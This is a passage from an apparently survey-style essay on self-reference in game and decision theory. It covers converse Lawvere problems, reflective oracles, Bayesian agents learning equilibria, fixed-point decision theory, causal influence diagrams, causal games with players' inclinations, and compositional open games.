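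This requires a stronger property, which Garrabrant (2017) defines in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*. A continuous function f from X to Y is ubiquitous if, for every continuous function g from X to Y, f(x) = g(x) for some x. The stronger problem is to find a space X with a ubiquitous function to [0, 1]^X. Any ubiquitous function is onto, because g can be a constant function with any value in Y.

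Let g assign to each agent B the policy that mirrors how opponents treat B. Since f is ubiquitous, there is an agent M whose own policy is the one that g assigns to M. So for every opponent A,

f_M(A) = f_A(M),

and M always cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. If g instead assigns the policy of doing the reverse, we get an agent N with f_N(A) = 1 − f_A(N), which always does the opposite.

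When M meets N, their probabilities must be equal and add up to 1, so both are one half. Each player's expected payoff in the running Prisoner's Dilemma is 2 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2. N also cooperates with probability one half against itself. When M plays itself, its rule allows any probability, as with two copiers.

An opponent that cooperates with M with probability q receives 2q − q = q, so its best choice is to cooperate with certainty. An opponent that cooperates with N with probability q receives 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q, so its best choice is to defect, which leaves N with a payoff of −1.

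### The search for a space of agents

David Simmons found partial negative answers, which another commenter on Garrabrant's post wrote up with proofs. No locally compact Polish space works, which rules out the line, the plane and most other spaces that come up in applications. No metric space works either if one requires uniform continuity, meaning that the precision an agent needs about its opponent can't depend on who the opponent is. Given any way of assigning policies to agents, Simmons constructs a policy that requires finer distinctions between opponents than the assignment can make.

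Suppose each agent is an infinite string of bits, and consider only the yes-or-no policies that depend on the first n bits of the opponent. There are 2^(2ⁿ) of these policies, so specifying one takes 2ⁿ bits. A policy that depends on ten bits of the opponent can take 1,024 bits to specify, so agents have to differ from one another in far more detail than they respond to.

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, gives a negative answer for topological spaces in general. According to the paper's theorem, the standard axioms of set theory imply that there is no space A with both of these properties:

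- [0, 1]^A has an exponential topology, which is one where a policy varies continuously exactly when its result varies continuously with the policy and the opponent together.
- There is a continuous function from A onto [0, 1]^A.

The theorem doesn't cover spaces without an exponential topology. Where it applies, it also settles the ubiquitous problem, since a ubiquitous function is onto.

The proof relies on the fact that Lawvere's fixed-point theorem gives an explicit recipe for the fixed point, while Brouwer's does not, and some computable functions have no computable fixed point. McCallum argues that a function from A onto [0, 1]^A would have to contain all the missing information, and that it can't. But such computable functions exist only in two or more dimensions. On the interval, a computable continuous function always has a computable fixed point, because either some fraction is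 a fixed point or one can close in on a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. The proof as written therefore doesn't seem to establish the result for [0, 1]. This objection comes from a standard fact about computable functions, not from a published reply. The October 2026 edition of Higuchi's survey still lists the paper as a preprint and does not reproduce its proofs. The problem is probably best regarded as open outside the cases that Simmons covered.

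McCallum also proposes a weaker positive answer that puts two topologies on the same set of agents, a fine one for agents as they act and a coarser one for agents as others observe them. Lawvere's proof then needs an extra condition, but the one in the paper is too strong. It would make the function from agents to policies continuous in the coarser topology as well. The set of agents is compact in that topology, so any infinite collection of agents clusters somewhere. A continuous function would then make the set of policies compact too, which it isn't.

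A positive answer exists in a different kind of mathematics. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own internal logic, in which a statement need not be either true or false. This topos contains a function from the natural numbers onto the set of all sequences of numbers in [0, 1]. We can treat each natural number as an agent and each sequence as a policy that lists the probabilities of cooperating with agents 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every policy then belongs to some agent, and Bauer and Hanson derive Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from Lawvere's, as Garrabrant had hoped to do in topology. If agents can only cooperate or defect with certainty, some policies still belong to no agent, by Cantor's diagonal argument.

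Their construction starts from a list of numbers that Joseph Miller discovered. If program n uses the list to compute a number in [0, 1], and the result doesn't depend on how the list is encoded, then the list's nth entry is that number. A program can look up its own entry, and if it returns one minus that entry, the entry must be one half.

### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

In computer science, an "oracle" is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer by itself. If two players of Matching Pennies try to predict each other by simulation, neither simulation ends, so they seem to need an oracle to do it. An oracle that determines whether ordinary programs halt isn't enough, because it can't in general predict programs that use the oracle.

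Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that can. A machine may toss coins and consult the oracle, and it returns 0 or 1. One can ask the oracle whether the probability that machine M returns 1 is greater than p. It must follow three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

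Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can't always answer yes, because the machine would then never return 1, and it can't always answer no, because the machine would then always return 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and the third rule allows a random answer. If the machine asks about 0.3 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 70% of the time.

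Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for all machines at once. The general proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it describes a machine that returns 1 with probability

(1 + payoff from action 1 − payoff from action 0) / 2.

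This value is greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the value is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The payoffs may depend on other agents that use the same oracle, and those agents may in turn depend on this one.

In Matching Pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let heads be action 1. The first player wants the coins to match and shows heads with probability r. The second wants them to differ and shows heads with probability s. The first player's machine returns 1 with probability s, and the second's with probability 1 − r. If s were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads (r = 1). The second would then always show tails (s = 0), which contradicts the assumption. The other cases in which r or s differs from 1/2 fail in the same way, which leaves r = s = 1/2, the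 game's Nash equilibrium. Neither player intends to randomise, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

This holds for every finite game in which each player has two actions. The players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules for the players' questions, and every Nash equilibrium arises from some oracle. The construction also extends to more actions. Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues turn certain finite sets of questions into a game and obtain an oracle for them from the game's equilibrium.

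This model describes its players with programs, just as it describes the rest of the world, whereas a table has to list them separately. But these agents use causal decision theory, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even against exact copies of themselves. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach, although nothing in their reasoning favours it.

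### Every program becomes an agent

The oracle also solves both converse Lawvere problems if "continuous" is replaced with "computable using the oracle". Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, numbers the machines and treats each one as an agent that takes an opponent's number as input. The obstacle is that some machines never halt, so their probability of cooperating isn't defined for every opponent.

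Eisenstat removes the obstacle by replacing each machine with one that always halts. Suppose the original returns 1 with probability 0.3. The replacement queries the oracle on whether this probability is greater than 0.5, and the answer is no. It then tosses a coin. On heads, it returns the answer as 0. On tails, it queries the oracle about 0.25, the midpoint of the remaining range, and the answer is yes. It tosses again, returning 1 on heads and moving on to 0.375 on tails. Each round ends the process with probability one half, so it is certain to end eventually. The chance of returning 1 is 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + …, which adds up to 0.3. If the original already halts, its replacement therefore has the same output probabilities. If the original never halts, the oracle still gives some answer to each query, so the replacement still halts.

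Every policy that is computable with the oracle now belongs to some agent. For the ubiquitous version, Eisenstat uses the recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own number. For any computable rule that assigns a policy to each number, some program finds its own number and carries out the policy that the rule assigns to it.

This is enough to build the matching agent. It takes an opponent's number, uses the oracle to find the probability that the opponent cooperates with it, and cooperates with the same probability. The opposing agent cooperates with the probability that its opponent defects, so when the two play each other, both cooperate half the time. Eisenstat uses the construction to derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's argument, but notes that the derivation is circular because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem.

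### Players who learn about each other

So far, the players have known one another's programs. Now suppose that two people repeatedly play Matching Pennies, in which one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Each believes that the other will always show heads or always show tails, so the best plan for each is to watch the other's first coin and choose their own coin to suit it in every later round. Whoever loses the first round then switches coins in the second, which the other player thought impossible.

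Each player's beliefs left out the kind of strategy that was the best response to them. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the others' actual strategies. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. A single Nash equilibrium is a trivial solution, since each player can be certain of the others' strategies from the start, leaving nothing to learn. Later work on richer classes produced mostly impossibility results.

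Reflective oracles provide a solution. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein published the first version in 2016, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends it. The paper's class consists of the strategies that a machine with the oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs about the class, so players can reason about players who reason about them without leaving the class.

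In a known game that repeats forever, players with these beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that such players can reach equilibria with randomised strategies, because Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to randomise.

The players may also not know which game they are in. The game can be one long sequence of moves, observations and rewards that never repeats, so this model includes both sequential structure and mutual prediction. The players use Thompson sampling, which means choosing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. They too converge to approximate equilibria in any computable game. Their strategies are not computable but are limit-computable, which means a program can produce approximations that converge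 to the right answer, though it can't compute how close each one is.

These players still treat their own strategy as separate from the world they have beliefs about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, which contain both the agent and its surroundings, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper again uses reflective oracles to ensure that an agent's hypotheses include the universe it really lives in.

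An agent that is uncertain about its own behaviour can learn about other agents from its own choices. The agents here use evidential decision theory and begin with beliefs that favour universes with short descriptions. A universe in which two agents run the same program is shorter to describe than one in which they run unrelated programs, so for each agent, cooperating is evidence that similar agents cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, these agents cooperate.

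Fallenstein et al. and Meulemans et al. both use an oracle to handle self-reference but reach opposite conclusions about replicas. The oracle makes mutual prediction consistent, but it doesn't determine whether an agent should treat its choice as evidence.

Meulemans and colleagues also define an equilibrium for their agents, inspired by Spohn's dependency equilibria. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given how similar the agents actually are, while in a subjective embedded equilibrium it is best given how similar the agent believes they are. The agents provably converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. This is a weaker guarantee because the beliefs that support an agent's policy may be wrong about actions it never tries.

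### Beliefs about beliefs

The same obstacle appears when players have beliefs without probabilities. The economist Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler analysed the following sentence:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

An assumption here is a strongest belief, one that sums up everything the person believes about the other. Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

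Suppose each of Ann's possible states of mind comes with a set of Bob's states that she considers possible, and each of Bob's comes with a set of Ann's. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, meaning that he rules out her actual state in every state of his that she considers possible. If the sentence is true, Ann is in a state x in which she believes that Bob assumes D. In every state of his that she considers possible, the states he considers possible for her are then exactly those in D.

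- If x is in D, Bob rules out x in every state that Ann considers possible. But he allows everything in D, so x can't be in D.
- If x is not in D, Ann considers possible some state in which Bob allows x. But he allows only what is in D, so x must be in D.

If Ann considers at least one state of Bob's possible, either answer leads to a contradiction, so no state x fits the sentence. Brandenburger and Keisler prove more generally that if players can have beliefs about everything ordinary first-order logic can express about their beliefs, the model is missing some assumption that a player could coherently hold.

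As Higuchi explains, Samson Abramsky and Jonathan Zvesper derived the paradox from a version of Lawvere's theorem for relations. The paradox is a missing row in a table whose yes-or-no entries show whether one person's state allows the other's. Players can still have beliefs about beliefs, but the theorem implies that no model can include all of them. A modeller has to limit the properties that players can form beliefs about, just as Garrabrant limited agents to continuous policies.

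### Beliefs that make themselves true

A single agent can face a loop too, if its beliefs affect the world. The LessWrong post *FixDT* uses the example of Harry Potter, who can walk through a wall to reach his train only if he believes he can. "FixDT" stands for fixed-point decision theory, a name the post credits to Garrabrant.

In ordinary decision theory, the agent starts with probabilities. Here it starts with a function f that takes the probabilities it might adopt and returns the ones that would then be accurate. The agent's probabilities must be a fixed point of f, because any others would be inaccurate once adopted. If there are several fixed points, the agent must choose the one with the highest expected payoff.

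For example, suppose someone who assigns probability p to getting through the wall succeeds with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. Each is accurate for someone who believes it, so evidence alone can't determine which to adopt. A person who wants to catch the train should choose 1.

The function f has to be continuous to guarantee a fixed point. When an agent considers the statement "I give this statement a probability below one half", f jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, so no probability the agent assigns is accurate. The post replaces the jump with a steep slope, treating continuity as a limit on how well the agent knows itself.

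The theory gives a rule for cases that Witsenhausen's model leaves undetermined. With transparent boxes, the strategy "take one box if it is full and both if it is empty" has two consistent outcomes. If the predictor responds to what the player expects to do, the player should expect to find the million. Likewise, two agents who each believe their chances of cooperating are linked can both settle on cooperation. The post concedes that this is little better than evidential decision theory, and it leaves a game theory for such agents to future work.

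It also proposes treating all actions as self-fulfilling beliefs. If a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is confident that the motor will run, the robot moves by expecting to move. The robot then needs no separate list of actions, because an action is just a part of the world that depends on its beliefs.

The main difficulty is learning f. An agent sees what happens, but not what would have happened if it had believed something else. Suppose there are two fixed points, one good and one bad, and a false hypothesis implies that only the bad one exists. An agent that believes the false hypothesis will settle at the bad one. There the false hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one, so no observation ever counts against it.

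Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. In the wall example, a belief of 0.6 gives a success rate of 0.648, and adopting 0.648 as the new belief gives about 0.716. A belief of 0.4 gives 0.352. Beliefs near one half therefore move away from it, towards 0 or 1. According to the post, agents should be able to learn fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, but not those that repel them. Unfortunately, the best fixed point may repel nearby beliefs.

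The post gives the example of a news network whose forecasts of bank failures help cause them. On average, about 5% more banks fail than the network predicts. A forecast of no failures would be accurate, but any other forecast would be too low. If the network keeps raising its forecast to match the latest count, the forecast doubles in about fifteen rounds. The network could lower its forecasts by 10%, but then they would no longer be honest, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

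When there are multiple fixed points, a reflective oracle selects one for all agents without regard to their payoffs, whereas a FixDT agent selects the one that is best for itself. To do this, the FixDT agent has to know what the fixed points are, and other agents may be making their own selections.

### What Cartesian frames would need

Sancho's post suggested using Cartesian frames to study problems like these. The table in Lawvere's proof is already a Cartesian frame. Its rows and columns are the same set of agents, and the world in each cell is the row agent's act. If each response is yes or no, an agent that can respond in every possible way to n kinds of weather needs 2ⁿ rows, and a frame can have that many. But if the columns are the agents themselves, the frame must have as many rows as columns, so it can't include every way of responding, because n never equals 2ⁿ.

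A frame also cannot express that a row and a column represent the same agent. The matching agent has to know how its opponent treats it, so it must be able to find itself among its opponent's columns. The modeller would have to add a function from rows to columns that maps each way the agent can be to the way it appears to others.

The worlds would have to include probabilities, and the agent's options would have to be continuous or computable. This would change the theorem that nothing is both observable and controllable. In the one-column frame, where option a₀ leads to world w₀ and option a₁ leads to w₁, suppose the agent can choose a₁ with a probability c(p) that depends continuously on p, the probability of w₁. The result is consistent if p = c(p), and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a p exists. The agent can then control whether w₁ happens and respond to how likely it is, but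 not to whether it happens.

This follows Garrabrant's suggestion to weaken observation, but the weaker notion needs a rule for choosing among fixed points. If c(p) = p for every p, every probability is a fixed point, and without such a rule the frame would have no definite entry for that option.

Reflective oracles already supply the probabilities, the self-reference and the choice of a fixed point. Frames could add an account of what each agent controls and observes. Fallenstein and colleagues assume a list of actions for each agent. FixDT has no such list, which makes it hard to explain how an agent could learn what it controls.

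## Causal diagrams and games built from parts

We can learn what an agent controls by setting its action from outside and seeing what else changes. Judea Pearl's causal diagrams make this test precise. Each variable is a node, and an arrow between two nodes means that the first directly influences the second. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and deletes the arrows into it, so it can change variables downstream but not upstream. To turn such a diagram into a game, we mark some variables as decisions and others as payoffs.

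### Influence diagrams

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) represents chance events as circles, decisions as squares and payoffs as diamonds. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shows what its value depends on. An arrow into a square shows what the player knows when deciding, so the player doesn't know the value of a node that has no arrow into that square. The arrows cannot form a loop.

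The diagram for Hume's farmers has two squares and two diamonds. Each square has an arrow to each diamond, because both decisions affect both payoffs. A fifth arrow runs from the first farmer's decision to the second's, because the second farmer sees whether the first has helped. If we delete that arrow, we get the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

The fifth arrow shows what the payoff table leaves out. The two people who press buttons in separate rooms have the same table as the farmers, but their diagram has no arrow between the two decisions, and the second person has four options instead of two.

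*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) points out that a diagram can also be much smaller than a tree. Suppose twenty people in turn choose between two moves, each seeing only the previous person's move, and each person's payoff depends only on that move and their own. The tree has 2²⁰ tips, over a million, while the diagram has 40 nodes and 58 arrows. Diagrams are more awkward when somebody may not get to move, because every node takes a value in every play. In the entry game, the incumbent's node must have a response as its value even if the entrant stays out, but that response then doesn't affect the payoffs.

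A decision rule is the part of a strategy that covers one decision. Koller and Milch call decision A strategically relevant to decision B if a player looking for the best rule at B needs to know the rule at A. The entrant needs to know the incumbent's rule, but the incumbent doesn't need to know the entrant's, because it sees whether the entrant has come in. We can therefore solve the incumbent's decision first and the entrant's second, which is backward induction. Koller and Milch's test for relevance uses only the diagram's arrows, and they use it to split large games into smaller ones that can be solved in sequence.

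This test can rule out an empty threat that subgame perfection allows in a tree. Suppose the entrant sees a coin toss before deciding, the incumbent never sees it, and the toss affects nobody's payoff. In the tree, the incumbent's decision points after heads and after tails form one information set, so no subgame begins after entry, and "Out, Fight" is subgame perfect. In the diagram, the coin has an arrow only to the entrant's decision, so the incumbent's decision can still be solved by itself, and the incumbent accommodates. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, report that a diagram often has more subgames than the corresponding tree and so rules out more threats of this kind.

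### A node for each rule

Hammond and colleagues call an influence diagram a causal game if all its arrows represent causes. They "mechanise" it by giving every node an extra parent. This parent is the decision rule if the node is a decision, and holds the governing probabilities or numbers if the node is a chance event or payoff. An arrow into a rule shows what the player takes into account when choosing it. The modeller must also state how players choose, for example that each rule is a best response to the others.

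An intervention can now happen before or after the players choose their rules. Suppose the entrant comes in, expecting the incumbent to accommodate. If we force the incumbent to fight after both rules are fixed, each firm gets −1. If we instead fix the incumbent's rule as "fight" and let the entrant respond, the entrant stays out and the incumbent gets 2. The second intervention is the commitment that a Cartesian frame couldn't fully represent.

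In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and may go to university before applying for a job. The firm sees only the worker's education. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. In one equilibrium, the firm hires every graduate and rejects everyone else, so both types of worker go to university, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

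Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows this when it chooses its rule, a degree carries no information, so the firm hires everybody and a worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know and keeps its old rule, the half without degrees get nothing, and the average payoff falls to 1.75. A diagram without nodes for rules can't distinguish these cases, because the lottery is the same in both.

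### When rules depend on each other

The arrows between rules, unlike the others, can form a cycle. If we require only that each rule be a best response, the incumbent's rule in the entry game depends on the entrant's, because fighting is as good as accommodating when nobody enters. The entrant's rule also depends on the incumbent's, which completes the cycle. If neither player randomises, the cycle has two solutions, which are the two Nash equilibria. If we also require the incumbent's rule to be best after entry, the arrow from the entrant's rule to the incumbent's disappears. This removes the cycle and the equilibrium that relies on an empty threat to fight.

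A cycle can have one solution, several or none, so Hammond and colleagues give a set of answers to a question about a game, one for each solution. For example, if we observe that the worker went to university, the expected payoff is 3.5 in some equilibria and 4 in another. This is less strict than Witsenhausen's condition that every combination of strategies must have exactly one outcome. In their games, any combination of rules still produces a definite play, and the cycle only restricts which combinations count as rational.

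A game may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies if a single player's decision rules form a cycle. Koller and Milch proved that such an equilibrium exists if no player's own rules form one. A penalty shooter who picks a side, forgets it and picks again needs to know each rule to choose the other, so the two rules form a cycle. Tewolde and colleagues showed that the shooter's game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

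We need not assume that players best-respond. We could instead require Row's rule to match Column's and Column's to be the opposite of Row's. If neither may randomise, the cycle has no solution. We can still draw the diagram, but nobody could play the game it describes.

### What the predictor responds to

In Newcomb's problem, the choice and the prediction both affect the payoff, but neither causes the other. A diagram of these three variables needs either a non-causal arrow between choice and prediction or an extra node for the player's predisposition. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses a node for the player's rule in place of the predisposition. Arrows run from this node to her act and to the mechanism that produces the prediction. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so the predictor responds to the rule alone.

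This goes beyond Hammond and colleagues' definition, which allows arrows only into the rules of decisions. We could stay within it by again making the predictor a second player. The two players' rules then form a cycle, and its only solution is the Nash equilibrium in which she takes both boxes. But if we fix her rule as "take one box" and let the predictor respond, the predictor fills that box.

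The main decision theories now differ in what they do to the diagram. Write U for the payoff, D for the act, and do(...) for an intervention:

- *Evidential* theory calculates E[U | D = d, what she sees]. It treats the act as evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction.
- *Causal* theory calculates E[U | do(D = d), what she sees]. The intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act carries no news about the prediction.
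- *Functional* theory calculates E[U | do(rule = r)]. Changing the rule changes both the act and the prediction, and what she sees does not enter the calculation.

Functional theory therefore departs from causal theory in two ways. It is "updateless", meaning that it evaluates whole rules without first taking the observation as given. It also uses a different notion of cause, which matters when the player faces a twin with the same source code. If setting her rule means changing the result of one physical copy of the code, the twin's rule stays as it was. If it means changing what the code does wherever it runs, the twin's rule changes too. The paper calls these physical and logical causation. Separating the two departures gives six theories:

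| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **Causal** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| **Functional, but not updateless** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **Updateless evidential** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless causal** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **Functional** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

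Whether an agent is updateless affects its choice in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but whether it reasons causally or evidentially does not. The reverse holds in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. A normal-form game can't represent the difference between updateless agents and agents that update, because its players observe nothing before they choose.

The diagram doesn't determine which theory is right, and its arrows contain disputed assumptions. The arrow from the rule to the prediction implies that changing the rule would change the prediction, which is false if the predictor works from the player's DNA at birth. The three theories also require different evidence. An evidential theorist can watch similar agents make the choice. A causal theorist needs an experiment that assigns acts at random in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. Nobody has worked out, even in principle,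 what experiment would reveal the effects of logical interventions.

If the transparent box responds to the player's act, the arrows form a loop between events, which these diagrams forbid. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* offers Witsenhausen's model as an alternative to causal graphs, and that model can at least describe such loops. The decision-theory paper avoids the loop and generalizes its method into the principle that accurate predictions should depend on an agent's rule and not on its decision.

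### Acting on a hunch

Elias Bareinboim's group at Columbia University finds a different gap in the standard models. A hidden factor may influence both what people feel inclined to do and what happens to them. For example, an investor's hunch may reflect something about the market that the investor couldn't put into words. Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim introduced causal normal-form games, which add such factors to single-round games, in *Counterfactual Rationality* (2025). Maiti and Bareinboim extended the idea to many rounds in *Sequential Causal Games* (2026), where they argue that game trees and influence diagrams can't distinguish following an inclination, overriding it with a fixed plan, and noticing it before deciding what to do.

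Their main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each prisoner's circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, are favourable with probability 0.4 and adverse with probability 0.6. Neither prisoner sees them, but they affect both the sentence and the prisoner's instinct. In the first environment, instinct reads the circumstances correctly, so the prisoner feels like cooperating when they are favourable and defecting when they are adverse. In the second, instinct gets this backwards. The average payoffs per round to each prisoner are:

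| | Instinct is right | Instinct is backwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Both follow instinct** | 0 | −2.4 |
| **Both do the opposite** | −2.4 | 0 |
| **Both always defect** | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| **Both play tit for tat** | −1 | −1 |

Anyone who ignores instinct sees the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same equilibria, in both environments. But two prisoners who use their instincts in the right way do better than two who always cooperate. In the first environment, a tit-for-tat player gets −3.56 against someone following instinct, who gets −0.08.

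*Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) makes the same point about Markov games, in which players act repeatedly and each new state depends on the previous state and their actions. For any Markov game with at least one real choice, Maiti and Bareinboim construct two causal games that look identical to players who ignore their inclinations. Following inclination earns less than the Nash equilibrium in one game and more in the other, and both gaps can be made arbitrarily large.

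These results show what a model loses by leaving out players' inclinations, but an ordinary game tree can include them. Chance moves first, each player privately sees an inclination, and then each chooses. "Follow it" and "do the opposite" are then ordinary strategies. One of the learning algorithms already treats each stage as such a game, with the inclination as the player's private information. A game tree can also include the hints from body language in an experiment with three-card poker, where players who could respond to those hints beat players using the standard equilibrium strategy. That strategy is an equilibrium of a game without such hints. The causal model adds an account of where inclinations come from, which one needs to predict what people will do when they don't deliberate.

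A player can notice an inclination and then defy it without creating a loop, because the inclination and the act are separate variables. She observes the first and controls the second, so neither variable is both observable and controllable. A predictor that read only her inclination could be wrong every time.

Players may also gain by limiting their own options. In Maiti and Bareinboim's "causal Nash equilibrium", each player first chooses whether to act on instinct, ignore it or use it as information, and then plays the resulting game. Like the incumbent's commitment to fight, this first choice matters because the other players respond to it.

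### Open games

All the models so far describe a complete game. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, instead build games from components called open games. Each component has two inputs, an observation and the payoff that results from its move, and two outputs, the move and anything it passes back to whatever came before it. In their example, you give a friend money to buy champagne. The bottle the friend hands back is an output of the friend's component and a payoff for yours.

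Formally, an open game consists of a set of strategies and three rules. The first gives the move for each strategy and observation. The second gives what the component passes back. The third determines which strategies are best responses in each context, where a context is an observation and a function from moves to payoffs. This function represents everything that happens after the move, so the component can be defined without specifying the rest of the game.

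Components placed side by side move simultaneously, but if they are joined end to end, the second can observe the first's move. To build the game between Hume's farmers, we duplicate the first farmer's move, send one copy to the second farmer and the other to the payoff function, and feed the payoffs back to both farmers. Suppose the second farmer's strategy is to copy the first farmer's move. The first farmer's context assigns 1 to cooperating and 0 to defecting, so cooperating is best. The second farmer observes cooperation and faces a context that assigns 1 to cooperating and 2 to defecting, so copying is not a best response and this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, as we found from the table.

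The composite has the same Nash equilibria as the ordinary game, including those that rest on empty threats. The best-response condition applies only at the observation that occurs, so an incumbent that observes "out" can still plan to fight entry.

This approach shows why a group may behave unlike any of its members. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each maximise their own payoff form a component that always defects twice, although a single player choosing both moves would cooperate. The definition of an open game therefore can't require every component to maximise something. The original version also doesn't record who the players are. Ghani and colleagues count two open games as equal if relabelling the strategies makes them match. By this standard, a finished Prisoner's Dilemma equals a game in which one person picks a number from 1 to 4 and receives that amount, because each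 has four strategy combinations, one of which is always the best response.

The original paper covers sequences in which a different player moves at each stage, everyone sees all earlier moves, and the options don't depend on those moves. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) extends this to general game trees, including those with information sets. The translation preserves the decision structure and the equilibria. It requires adding an explicit record of which player controls which decisions, as well as operators that select between games, since a move in a tree can determine what comes next. According to *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023), later work also covers Bayesian games, in which players have private information.

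Cartesian frames have operations similar to those of open games but use them differently. The tensor of two frames forms a team with one combined set of options, while open games placed side by side keep a separate goal for each decision. The sum, in which a supervisor picks which robot to be, resembles the operators that select between games. The two formalisms differ most in how they represent sequence. In an open game, the modeller decides who sees what by drawing a connection, whereas in a frame the modeller infers who sees what from the pattern of worlds. The connections also determine how open games fit together, while the members' frames may not show whether Alice and Bob are the whole team. Every frame has a dual that swaps agent and environment, but an open game that contains a decision has no such reversal.

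Open games limit self-reference because their forward and backward connections follow different rules. Forward connections carry what has already happened, and backward connections carry future results that a player is reasoning about. A forward connection can bend back, so that the result of a move becomes a payoff for the player who made it. A backward connection can't bend forwards, because the player would then observe the future. The contents of the transparent box therefore can't depend on the act of a player who has already looked inside it. As in Witsenhausen's model, we can avoid the loop by having the player first choose a strategy, which the predictor then observes.

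Open games can express a weaker kind of self-reference through players' goals. Instead of maximising a number, a player can aim for a fixed point, a move that equals the outcome the player receives. Suppose two players each have the same two moves, and each receives the other's move as an outcome. If both aim for a fixed point, the equilibria are the two pairs in which their moves match. If one wants to match and the other to differ, the game is Matching Pennies, where every pair of moves has an outcome but none is an equilibrium.

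Ghani and colleagues suggest that a more symmetrical theory may be possible for computable strategies. It would build on a branch of mathematics called the geometry of interaction, in which the forward and backward flows can depend on each other.
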